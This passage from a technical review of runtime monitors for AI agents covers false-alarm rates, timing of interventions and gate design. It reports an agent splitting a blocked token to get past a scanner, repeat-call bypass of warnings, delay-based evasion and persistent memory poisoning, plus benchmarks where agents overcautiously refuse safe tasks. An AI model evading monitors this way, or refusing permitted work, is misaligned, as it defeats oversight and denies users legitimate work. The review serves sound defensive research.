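| 29.3% | 2.4% of alarms true | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| 0.8% | 47% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.07% | 91% | 50% | 9% |

The middle row uses the false-positive rate that ContrAgent reached when it had a list of legitimate targets for each task. Even then, about 11 of every 12 alarms would be false if one run in 1,000 were harmful.

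A rate as low as 0.07% is also hard to confirm. A tester would need about 4,300 independent harmless runs with no alarms to show with 95% confidence that a monitor fires on fewer than 0.07% of harmless runs, but the GPT-4o recordings in AgentDojo contain 123 harmless runs.

Axelsson's example was a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector caught 70% of those 20 records and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, 58% of its alarms would be true. If it raised one false alarm per 1,000 instead, only about 2% would be true, even if it caught every intrusion record. Axelsson expected that if only a small share of alarms were true, the security officer would learn to ignore them all, even when there were few enough to investigate.

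A low share of true alarms can be acceptable if the harm is severe and alarms are quick to check. At one minute per alarm, finding one harmful run among 420 alarms takes seven hours, which may be worth it to save a company's only backups. But alarms that are so often false are a poor basis for blocking actions automatically.

### Small errors over long runs

A long run also gives a monitor more opportunities to make a mistake. If each step has a probability p of causing a false alarm, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is:

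1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If we assume a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of steps, a harmless run of 500 steps has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. To meet the 0.07% target for the whole run, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in 700,000.

Anthropic tested its learned monitor on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, and it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which is higher than the assumed rate. At that rate, 87% of harmless runs with 500 independent calls would contain at least one false block. Anthropic's software therefore returns a refusal to the agent instead of ending the run, so the agent can try another approach.

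The assumption that false alarms are independent is the weaker one, because a misclassified tool causes the same error every time it is used. False alarms then occur in fewer runs, with more in each. Taint rules can have the same effect, since fetching one outside page at step 10 can cause an alarm at every later write.

*E-valuator* (2025) describes a way to limit the false alarm rate for a whole run instead of for each step. Another program scores the agent's steps. The method combines the scores so far into a measure of the evidence that the run will fail, and raises an alarm if this measure exceeds a threshold. One suitable measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the scores in failing runs divided by their probability in successful runs. The probability that this ratio ever exceeds 1/α in a successful run is at most α, however long the run is. A threshold of 20 therefore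 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

This method requires the score distributions of successful and failing runs, but a temporal rule only outputs yes or no. A higher threshold also delays some correct alarms and prevents others. A 5% false-alarm rate would still be about 70 times too high for half of the alarms to be correct in the example above.

### Rules tied to a payee or recipient

More exact rules can reduce false alarms, as two banking runs from AgentDojo illustrate. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to an account that the lookup listed as a past business partner's. In the attack, the money goes to an account that appears only in the text of a malicious email. A rule against unapproved payments flags both runs, because neither contains an approval.

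The payee rule that Kekatos and colleagues also tested with planted entries flags only the attack:

G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))

Here known_payee(p) is true when account data in the trace lists p as a sender or recipient. A similar rule for AgentDojo's workspace setting allows emails only to people who have appeared in contact, participant or sender fields. The table gives GPT-4o results for each rule alone, so the figures differ from those for all five general rules together.

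| Setting | What the rule forbids | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any unapproved payment | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking | Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Workspace | Any unapproved sending or sharing | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Workspace | Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

These improvements come from only five banking runs and two workspace runs, so Kekatos and colleagues pooled the harmless runs of all the models, which gave 700 for banking and 1,376 for workspace. The exact rules removed alarms from 75 of the banking runs and 37 of the workspace runs, and added none. McNemar's test, which compares paired results, gave p-values of about 10⁻²³ for banking and 10⁻¹¹ for workspace.

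The p-values are less informative than they look. An exact rule fires only where the general rule also fires, so it could not have added any alarms. The pooled runs also repeat a small set of tasks with different models. The size of the change is more useful. Benign firing fell by about 11 percentage points for banking and 3 for workspace. The payee rule reduced benign firing on banking runs for 20 of 22 models and made no difference for the other two.

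The gain was smaller within the full set of five rules. When Kekatos and colleagues substituted both exact rules, the share of harmless runs that triggered an alarm across AgentDojo's four settings fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, and the share of harmful runs detected fell from 69.9% to 69.4%. Many harmless runs still triggered one of the other general rules. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, the share of alarms that were correct would rise from 0.24% to about 0.29%.

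The detection rate divided by the benign firing rate is the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds that a run is harmful. This factor rose from 1.80 to 2.92 for banking and from 2.79 to 3.61 for workspace, but these rules are still far from the target. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, the factor has to be about 1,000 for half of the alarms to come from harmful runs.

The payee rule flags only payments to someone new, so every harmless banking run it still flags includes one, such as a first rent payment to a new landlord. A monitor needs more information to allow that payment, such as the user's confirmation of the account number. The attacks that the payee rule newly misses send money to accounts already listed in the data.

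### Harmless twins as a test

A monitor that flags every scheduled job will catch every harmful one, so a test also needs harmless runs that closely resemble the harmful ones. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs harmful tasks with similar harmless ones to test agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one task, a user asks the agent to book a spa session for a client named Mei. Her record shows that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. In the harmless version, the tub is at 32 °C, so the same booking is safe.

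SEAM has 600 scenarios, each in five versions. In one version, the harm appears only when the agent combines information from different screens. Three others state the danger outright, and the fifth is a harmless counterpart. A program checks the website's log to determine whether the agent confirmed the harmful booking, so the scoring doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

The twins change how one would interpret the results. Some selected configurations are:

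| Agent | Harmful action, when the harm is only on screen | Twin completed | Twin stopped without completing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no thinking | 91.6% | 99.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, no thinking | 0.7% | 65.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low effort | 3.6% | 83.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, high effort | 0.2% | 24.2% | 1.1% |

GPT-6.1-sol took fewer harmful actions at high effort than at low effort, but at high effort it usually reached the step limit or gave no valid action, even on the harmless task. Claude Opus 5 also avoided nearly all the harm, but it stopped on about a third of the safe bookings. Twins therefore help distinguish an agent that recognises danger from one that is too cautious or cannot finish the work.

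*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern using pairs of tasks in which the authorised task looks risky and the forbidden one looks routine. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorised ones. In 16 of the 17 configurations tested, the most common failure on a pair was mishandling only the authorised task.

Neither benchmark tests a temporal monitor, but the same design would work for one. The tester would replay both runs in each pair and count the pairs in which the monitor flags only the harmful run. A monitor that flags every scheduled job would score zero. The rate at which the monitor flags the harmless twins should not be used as b in the base-rate formula, because twins are chosen to look like harmful runs and a monitor will probably flag them more often than ordinary work.

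Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, came closer to testing a monitor this way. They studied what happens when something changes between an agent's decision and its action. For example, an agent decides to publish a copy of a dataset that has passed validation. Before it does so, either the validation result changes to "failed" or someone updates an audit field that has no effect on safety. The team compared three checks on 16 kinds of operation in a database:

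| The check blocks the action if | Harmless changes blocked | Dangers missed outside the listed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| anything in the system has changed | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| the item itself has changed | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| a listed safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 5 of 5 |

All three checks stopped every danger that the listed conditions covered. The most exact check also let every harmless change through, but it missed all five unlisted dangers, including granting access after its approval had expired. The broader checks caught three of these five because the item had changed, without information about why the change mattered. The same team wrote the conditions and the program that judged the results, so the exact check's perfect score on listed dangers is a best case.

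The cleanup rule resembles the middle check. Under ¬write(f) S approve(f), any rewrite of f cancels the approval, even if the agent only corrects a comment. A rule that checked only whether f still leaves the backups alone would avoid that false alarm, but it would also allow a rewritten f to delete the customer database.

### What the remedies cost

Each way of reducing false alarms either lets some harm through or takes up someone's time.

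| Remedy | Harm it can miss | Human attention it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tie the rule to an object | Attacks through known payees or files, and dangers nobody listed | Confirming new payees and files |
| Ask for approval at the planting step | Harm that the user approves without noticing | One decision per plan |
| Ignore suspicious steps after a time limit | Harm that waits longer than the limit | None |
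| Let approvals expire | Harm that the approval covers before it expires | Repeated approvals of the same plan |
| Use alarms only to sort runs for review | Harm that happens before the review | Reading every flagged run |

Asking the user at the planting step is practical because the user is usually present when the agent schedules a job and absent when it runs. Some evidence also suggests that people examine plans more carefully than single commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of plans. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

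Frequent questions make approval less reliable. In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests, and 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was comparing them with its own automatic check. If users reviewed the cleanup script no more carefully than the testers did, about 86% would approve the harmful version, and the cleanup rule would then let it run.

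If approvals expire, the number of false alarms and renewals depends on how often a job runs. For a harmless weekly job, a 24-hour limit may cause an alarm every week, while a 30-day limit would require about 12 renewals a year. A time limit on suspicious steps requires no renewals, but an attacker can wait until it has passed. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in an email assistant's memory and found that the instructions could still take effect after 100 harmless sessions.

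Das and colleagues also tested four defences for the assistant's memory. These reduced attack success from as much as 85–100% to 0–5% in most configurations. The loss of useful function varied widely between tasks, because a defence can leave one kind of work unaffected but make another impossible. False alarm rates can also vary between tasks in ways that an average hides, so an operator whose agents mainly run scheduled jobs needs the rate for those jobs.

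Kekatos and colleagues recommend their general rules for sorting runs, not for blocking actions. The monitor flags 70.1% of attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs, so reviewing the flagged runs would uncover about 2.4 times as many attacks as reviewing the same number of runs at random. But with 1,000 runs a day, one of them harmful, reviewers would get about 293 alarms. At five minutes each, these would take more than 24 hours of work a day, and the monitor would still miss the harmful run on about three days in ten.

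A second automatic stage can reduce that work. Anthropic's check first applies a fast filter, then has a language model reason about whatever the filter flags. The second stage lowered the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a general request to clean up as permission for a specific destructive command. A temporal rule that accepts only approval for file f specifically would prevent that mistake, but it would also flag harmless scripts whose users thought the general request was enough.

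## Can the harm be stopped in time?

If the cleanup rule is violated on Sunday when the scheduler starts the script, the backups are one event away from deletion. An alarm at that moment may save them, depending on what the monitor can do besides report and whether the scheduler waits for the monitor's verdict.

### Halting, editing and observing

The simplest way to enforce a rule is to halt the run just before an action that would break it. Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor limited to halting runs can enforce only safety properties. It decides from the events so far, so if it halts one run at some point, it halts every run that begins with the same events. Every run it rejects therefore has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into compliance, which makes the rule a safety property.

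The cleanup rule and many other rules for agents are safety properties. In an example from *VIGIL* (2026), which describes an enforcement system for agent skills, certain output files must pass validation before the agent hands them over. But halting the agent can't enforce a rule that requires a later action. If an agent has scheduled a job, stopping the agent won't make it report the job.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can also suppress an action without stopping the run, or insert an action of its own. It could enforce the reporting rule by holding back the call that schedules f until the agent sends its report, then inserting the call and letting the report through. If the agent never reports the job, the job is never scheduled. This only works for actions whose results the agent doesn't need right away. An agent that asks to read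 a file, for example, usually needs the contents before it can continue.

Edit automata can intercept every action, but real monitors often can't. David Basin and colleagues therefore distinguished actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can observe the passing of time but can't prevent it. The rule "report every scheduled job within 24 hours" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by halting the agent, because the deadline will still pass. In the cleanup story, a monitor in the agent's software can control e2 and e3, when the agent writes and schedules f. If it can only read the scheduler's log, it detects the run at e5 after f has started.

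### Four conditions for prevention

Ferrando proves that no unsafe action takes effect if four conditions hold:

1. Every relevant action passes through a gate that can hold it.
2. The gate handles actions one at a time, so it checks each action against what has actually happened.
3. The gate waits for the monitor's verdict and rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. An action doesn't happen if the gate rejects it or if the monitor fails to give a verdict.

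The proof is by induction. The record of completed actions is safe at the start because nothing has happened yet. Rejecting an action leaves the record unchanged, and the third condition ensures that releasing an action keeps the record safe.

Each condition can fail in the cleanup story. The first fails if the scheduler starts f without going through a gate. The second fails if another session rewrites f just after the gate checks it, so the gate should run the exact copy it checked. The third fails if the monitor reads the logs in the background while f is already running.

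The fourth fails if the gate lets actions through whenever the monitor doesn't respond, which engineers call failing open. A gate that fails closed blocks them instead, so if the monitor crashes on Saturday, the gate will also stop Sunday's harmless jobs, perhaps including the one that makes new backups.

Ferrando also distinguishes an attempt from its effect. If the agent tries to run an unapproved script and the gate refuses, the audit record should include the attempt, even though the script never ran. If the monitor counted the attempt as a permanent violation, the gate would refuse every later request. Resetting the monitor after each refusal would fix this, but it could also erase the record that an approval was given or withdrawn. Ferrando's gate instead judges only the current request, using the history of what took effect.

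In a test of this design, an agent handled security incidents under two monitors. One checked that the agent had a recent approval and a recent checkpoint before it repaired anything, and the other checked where reports were going and what they contained. Over seven scripted runs, the agent made 34 requests, 6 of them unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together they stopped all six and blocked none of the safe ones, including those that followed a refusal. Ferrando wrote the requests for the test, so the test confirms that the gate works as designed but doesn't measure how often it would fail with real agents.

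### Where to hold the cleanup script

A gate could hold the script at several points:

| Point | What the monitor can check | How to undo the preparation | Cost of holding it here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (e2) | The text of f and the page it came from | Delete the file | Interrupts ordinary coding work |
| Scheduling (e3) | Also when f will run, and with what access | Cancel the job | One question per job, usually with the user present |
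| Running (e5) | Also any later changes to f or its approval | Cancel the run | The job may have to wait for an absent user |
| Deleting (e6) | Also which files are about to go | Stop f, but any files already deleted need another copy | May leave f half finished |

Waiting gives the monitor more information, and nothing is lost before e6. But it is harder to intervene at the later points, because the agent's software isn't involved and the user is less likely to be available.

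Scheduling is probably the best time to ask the user, but a check at e3 alone misses a rewrite on Friday. The gate could store a hash of the version the user approved, and the scheduler could compare it with the file's hash on Sunday and involve a person only if the file had changed. If the scheduler can't be modified to do this, the gate could instead schedule a small program that checks the hash before starting f. The agent must not be able to change that program or the stored hash.

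CaMeLoT, the plan checker built by Nikolaou and colleagues, intervenes even earlier. A plan to write a script and schedule it without asking the user would break a rule that requires approval before scheduling. But the script doesn't exist yet when CaMeLoT checks the plan, so the check can't consider its contents.

Stopping a script that has already started can also cause harm. Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a procedure halfway can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, a harmless f might move old logs to another disk and then update the index that records where they are. If a monitor stopped f between these steps, the index would be wrong. Aircraft have a similar problem because they can't halt in flight, so their monitors may switch to a simpler controller instead.

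### How much warning the alarms give

Kekatos and colleagues measured when their five general rules first raised an alarm in recorded attacks. For AgentDojo, their measurements cover the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o.

| First alarm | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At the final harmful call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

Early alarms on AgentDojo had a median lead of one call, a mean of 2.2 and a maximum of 13. Alarms come later on STAC because each chain is designed so that only the last call is harmful.

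An alarm at the harmful call is still in time if a gate holds the call during the check. A gate using these rules could have stopped up to 70.1% of the AgentDojo attacks, although the team only replayed recordings and didn't block any calls. If the monitor only notifies a person, a warning one call ahead will often be too late, because an agent may make its next call within seconds. Deferred harm can leave more time to respond. In the cleanup story, the report at e4 and the run at e5 are consecutive events but happen several days apart.

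Some of the early alarms may also have come early by luck. The rules fire on any unapproved payment or message, so the first alarm in an attack may have come from an ordinary email that the user had requested. An operator who investigated that email would have found nothing wrong.

### When an alarm is too early

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) counts a monitor's first alarm as a success only if it falls within a "harm window". The window opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes with the tool call that achieves the attacker's overall goal. In one of the paper's transcripts, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit if its first alarm comes between messages 25 and 68.

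The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts and covers prompt injections as well as decomposition attacks, in which the user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent. The median window is 10 messages for decomposition attacks and 2 for injections.

The monitors were language models, and most gave each message or action a suspicion score. The table shows results for one model, Gemma 4, with thresholds set to raise alarms on at most 10% of harmless runs.

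| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: any alarm | Decomposition: first alarm in window | Injection: any alarm | Injection: first alarm in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The whole conversation, for harmful intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | – | – |
| The whole conversation, for a harmful current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
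| Suspicious quotes selected by another model call | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The monitor that looked for harmful intent has no injection figures because no threshold kept its false alarms below 10%. On decomposition attacks, all four monitors detected most of the harmful runs, but at least half of the time their first alarm fell outside the window, almost always because it came too early. When Pramod and colleagues examined a sample, they found that preparatory steps that caused no direct harm had often triggered the alarms.

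The in-window figures for decomposition are somewhat too high, because the team chose the thresholds on the same runs it used for scoring. Choosing them on separate runs lowered the figures by about 12 percentage points on average. One language model wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and language models also labelled where the decomposition windows open. None of the monitors used temporal logic.

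For deferred harm, it isn't clear that an alarm during preparation should count as a failure. Stopping the agent then may be an overreaction, but asking the user a question could be the right response. The window can also close too early. In the cleanup story, it would probably close at e3, the agent's last call towards the deletion, so an alarm on Saturday would count as late even though the user could still cancel the job.

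*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that suits deferred harm better. The window opens when the risk first becomes visible and closes at the last step where intervening would still prevent the harm. Gu, Gao and colleagues trained a language model to choose between continuing, asking for clarification and stopping. It scored best if it continued before the first sign of risk, asked while a question could still help, and stopped once the agent was about to break the policy. On the cleanup script, this scoring would favour asking at e3, and the window would stay open until e5.

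The smaller version of their monitor first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of unsafe runs and one step before it in 29.4%. It intervened earlier than that in 19.5%, and too late or never in 21.3%. It also interrupted 20% of safe runs. Two open-source monitors from other teams let fewer violations through than it did, but interrupted about 59% and 65% of safe runs. Four commercial language models, prompted to act as monitors, also let fewer through and interrupted only 12% to 25% of safe runs.

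### What blocking does to an agent's work

All these timing results come from recorded runs. A live agent can try something else when a gate blocks it, so blocking can affect both safety and how much work gets done.

Agent-C, the system built by Kamath and colleagues, intervenes while the language model is still writing a tool call. It reads the partial call and uses a solver to check whether the call would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C goes back and makes the model generate something else. This requires access that outsiders don't have to commercial models, so with those models Agent-C regenerates the whole call.

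On customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, Agent-C raised compliance with the tool-use policies from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Task completion also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so some of this gain may reflect better compliance. In one test, a user demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original payment method. Claude tried to make the refund when it had no guardrail, but refused and passed the case to a human when it ran with Agent-C.

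Xiao and colleagues also tested ContrAgent on live agents, using SOPBench's customer-service tasks. Some tasks involve requests that the written procedure permits, and others involve requests that it forbids. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given 40 tasks in each of seven domains.

| Enforcement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
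| The procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second language model that checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The second language model blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but it also prevented most of the permitted work. ContrAgent's advantage over prompting grew with the number of conditions in the procedure. For tasks with ten or more conditions, agents with the procedure in their prompt completed 18% of permitted tasks, while agents under ContrAgent completed at least 77%. With a weaker model, prompting blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent blocked 98%.

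When ContrAgent blocks a call, it tells the agent why and can suggest what to do first, such as checking the refund policy. This helps explain why so few permitted tasks failed. In the healthcare tasks, where completion fell from 90% to 83%, the agent received the message but did not try again.

These results are strong evidence that a temporal monitor can enforce a known procedure with little downside. They are weaker evidence that it can catch unfamiliar dangers, because the rules came from the same procedures that the benchmark uses for scoring. The tasks also involve no delayed execution. Agent-C acts only on calls that a model generates, so it could stop the cleanup script at e2 or e3 but not when the script runs on Sunday.

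Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways for their system, AgentLTL, to respond to a violation. With "block-and-warn", the monitor blocks the call and explains why, but lets it through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. With "soft-block", the monitor ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule. They tested seven models on multi-step procedures with simple arithmetic tools and scored each run from 0 to 1 on how well it followed the rules.

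Block-and-warn improved the average score of five models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score, for example, rose from 0.596 to 0.867. Soft-block was the worst of the three settings for four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose score fell to 0.530. Elkoussy and Perez explain that an agent can't recover from its mistakes once its run is ended.

Block-and-warn suits honest mistakes, but it would be a poor defence against an attack because a hijacked agent could get any call through by repeating it. Under strict blocking, an agent may still look for a way around the rule, as OpenAI's internal model did when it split an access token into fragments after a scanner had blocked it. The rule therefore has to cover every available route to the harmful outcome, or blocking may only change which route the agent takes.

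### Predicting harm from earlier runs

Another way to gain time is to estimate where a run is heading. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of the same name that does this with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. Each state is a list of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen.

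To build the chain, ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. Let n(s, s′) be the number of moves from state s to state s′, n(s) the total number of moves out of s, and k(s) the number of states that could possibly follow s. The estimated probability of moving from s to s′ is:

P(s′ | s) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k(s))

The added 1 gives a nonzero probability to possible moves that no recorded run contains. ProbGuard uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that a run in the current state will never reach an unsafe state. If that chance falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

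Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest threshold, stopping the agent prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour but also most of the useful work. Warnings allowed much more of the work and still reduced unsafe runs by about two thirds.

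ProbGuard was also tested on a driving simulator whose controller isn't a language model. At θ = 0.3, it warned of all seven tested violations, between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before they happened, and raised no false alarms on the safe runs. At θ = 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe run.

Rare, deliberate harm is a much harder case for this method. Suppose 1,000 recorded runs reach the state "an unapproved script is scheduled", and three of them end with deleted backups. The estimated chance of staying safe is then about 99.7%, far above every threshold in these tests, so ProbGuard would not intervene. With a threshold of 99.8%, it would intervene every time an agent reached this state, and nearly all of these would be false alarms. The harmful script and the harmless ones get the same estimate unless a predicate puts them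 in different states.

Estimates of such small risks also need a lot of data. According to Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 185 to 1,016 recorded runs are enough to keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. An error that large would hide a risk of 0.3%. Their experiments used only 30 runs per scenario or task.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that the chain can also be wrong about delayed effects and behaviour that depends on history, because it keeps only the current state. In the driving tests, they partly addressed this by combining the chain with an automaton that tracks deadlines, and a version for the cleanup script could similarly track whether f has a current approval. But if an agent behaves normally until a trigger arrives, it has the same state before the trigger as a harmless agent, and therefore the same estimated risk. The method is better suited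 to accidents such as an unattended stove, which happen often enough to appear in the recorded runs and develop through states that the predicates can describe.

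## What has monitoring software, aircraft and other machines shown?

Most of the evidence on AI agents comes from benchmarks and replayed recordings. Outside AI, researchers have run temporal monitors on large companies' logs and on board aircraft. Unlike most benchmarks, their reports cover how people develop usable rules and what happens to a monitor when the system around it changes.

### Three large software systems

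David Basin's group at ETH Zurich develops the first-order monitor MonPoly and has tried it on three large systems.

| | Nokia | Google | Internet Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the rules | Use of personal data from phones | Logins, remote sessions and updates on company computers | Faults and attacks on a public computing platform |
| Scale | Roughly 260 million events | 26 billion events in two years, from over 35,000 computers | About 1,500 log entries per second, from over 1,200 machines |
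| When the monitor ran | On collected logs | On collected logs | On test logs, and on a production log replayed in real time |

The Nokia data came from a study of phone users. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) mentions phone locations and information about calls and text messages. *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* (Basin, Krstić and colleagues) describes some of the rules. Data could go only to certain systems, staff had to anonymise it before sharing it, and a deletion request had to lead to deletion from all the appropriate systems. The deletion rule resembles the rule that an agent must report every job it schedules, because in both, one event creates a duty that later events have to fulfil.

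The main difficulty was determining the order of events, because different parts of the system kept their own logs. Basin, Harvan and colleagues (2013) explain in *Monitoring Data Usage in Distributed Systems* that such logs determine only part of the order, while a rule may depend on all of it. Two logs that each contain ten events from the same second can be merged in 184,756 ways. Checking every possible order is intractable in general, so the team identified kinds of rules for which checking one representative order is enough. Basin, Harvan and colleagues (2011) had already encountered the same problem in *Monitoring Usage-Control Policies in Distributed Systems*, with an application that produced millions of log entries a day.

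One solution is to treat events with the same timestamp as simultaneous and write rules that don't depend on their order. For example, a Google rule allowed an employee to use a login tool only if the computer had updated itself in the last three days. The formula also accepted an update with the same timestamp as the login, whichever came first.

This lesson applies to agents, since an approval service and a scheduler also keep separate logs. But the cleanup rule must treat ties more strictly. If the user's approval and a rewrite of f have the same timestamp, a lenient formula would let the agent change f just after the approval. The monitor should accept an approval only if its timestamp is later than that of the last write. This would rarely cause a false alarm, because a person needs more than a second to read a script.

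Late messages are an easier problem if their timestamps are reliable. *POLÍMON* (Klaedtke, 2024) presents a monitor that accepts messages in any order. The monitor treats gaps as "unknown" and never retracts a verdict when a missing event arrives.

### Rules with exceptions at Google

*Scalable Offline Monitoring* (Basin, Caronni and colleagues, 2014) checked six rules on the Google logs. One limited remote sessions to 24 hours. Another covered an update program that could skip an update if the computer had updated recently. Whenever the program skipped one for this reason, the log had to contain a successful update from the previous 24 hours.

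That rule checks a program's claim about the past against an independent record. A monitor for agents could do the same with a claim in an agent's memory that the user has already approved a script.

Several rules needed exceptions. One required each computer to update at least once every three days, but this made no sense for a computer that was switched off, disconnected or newly installed. To exclude new computers, the formula applied only to those that had been running at some point between one and two days earlier. This exception also excludes an old computer that was switched off throughout that day. Exceptions in rules for agents would create similar gaps. For example, a rule that exempts scripts in a temporary folder would give an attacker a reason to put scripts there.

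People can also make mistakes when writing the formula. *Checking System Compliance by Slicing and Monitoring Logs*, by Harvan and colleagues, describes the same audit but gives the limit for skipped updates as 24 hours in words and three days in the formula. The 2014 paper gives one day in both places. A monitor using the three-day formula would have accepted a computer last updated two days earlier.

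Basin and colleagues did not publish the violations they found because the logs were sensitive. They say some employees used their computers for sensitive work on Monday before letting them update after the weekend. The monitor also helped show when updates had stopped working properly on certain types of computer. The audit is therefore evidence that temporal rules can help find bad habits and faulty configurations across a large organisation, but Basin and colleagues report no detection rate for attacks or false-alarm rate.

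Scale was less of an obstacle. The team divided the logs by computer into 10,000 parts and spread them over 1,000 machines. Checking two years of logs took between 2 and 2.5 hours for each of five rules. The rule about remote sessions took almost 12 hours, mostly because a single part took nearly 11. An operator could similarly divide agents' logs by file to check the cleanup rule. Dividing them by session would separate the writing of f from its execution. A rule that follows copies from file to file is harder to divide, because one monitor must receive the events for every file in the chain.

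### How the Internet Computer's rules came about

The Internet Computer runs applications on machines that belong to many different owners. The machines form groups, and the machines in a group run the same applications and must agree on each new block of requests. Basin, Dietiker and colleagues, in *Monitoring the Internet Computer*, presented eight rules for this platform in 2023. Some of them were:

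- No machine logs an error at either of the two most serious levels.
- No data centre has more than two unplanned restarts in 30 minutes.
- A group completes its next block within 80 seconds of the previous one.
- A machine logs messages about as often as the other machines in its group.

A block normally takes about one second, so the 80-second limit was generous. Setting a limit let a monitor detect when the system had failed to make progress as expected. Another rule required a machine to eventually recover if its data diverged from its group's. For that rule, the team used the end of each test as the deadline, which doesn't work in production because the log has no end.

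The team drafted formulas from descriptions in ordinary language, tried them on sample logs, and sorted the violations into real bugs, imprecise rules and mistakes in the formula. By publication, they had found more kinds of real bugs while developing the rules than while monitoring the final versions, perhaps partly because engineers fixed the bugs as they appeared. Even so, this suggests that an operator should first run a new rule for agents in report-only mode and examine every alarm before letting the rule block anything.

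The finished rules were much longer than their descriptions. The rule about blocks has 56 operators, mainly because it has to exclude periods when machines join or leave a group. By comparison, the most complex rule the team found in earlier case studies has 44. The cleanup rule has seven, and it would probably grow similarly once someone added exceptions for software updates, shared folders and scripts that one agent writes for another.

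People also disagree about who should write such rules. Colombo and Pace, who worked on monitors for financial transactions, argue that a quality-assurance team should write them rather than the system's developers. Basin and colleagues agree only in part, because they needed software engineers to explain what the log entries meant and to add missing information. For agents, an operator who knows which actions are harmful would need help from someone who knows what the tools record.

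### Logs that lack events or change their meaning

In most cases, the Internet Computer's existing logs did not contain enough information to check the rules. Developers extended some log messages, but the team dropped several draft rules because logging the necessary events wasn't feasible. Four of the eight final rules work only on test logs because they need detailed entries that the production system leaves out to reduce load.

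Of the four rules that work in production, the two about serious errors and restarts kept up with a real-time replay. The rule comparing logging rates fell behind after about 13 minutes, and the rule against unauthorised connections reached the ten-minute limit on delay immediately. Running several monitors in parallel helped, but not enough. For agents, speed should become a problem mainly if an operator also feeds every file operation on a busy server into the monitor.

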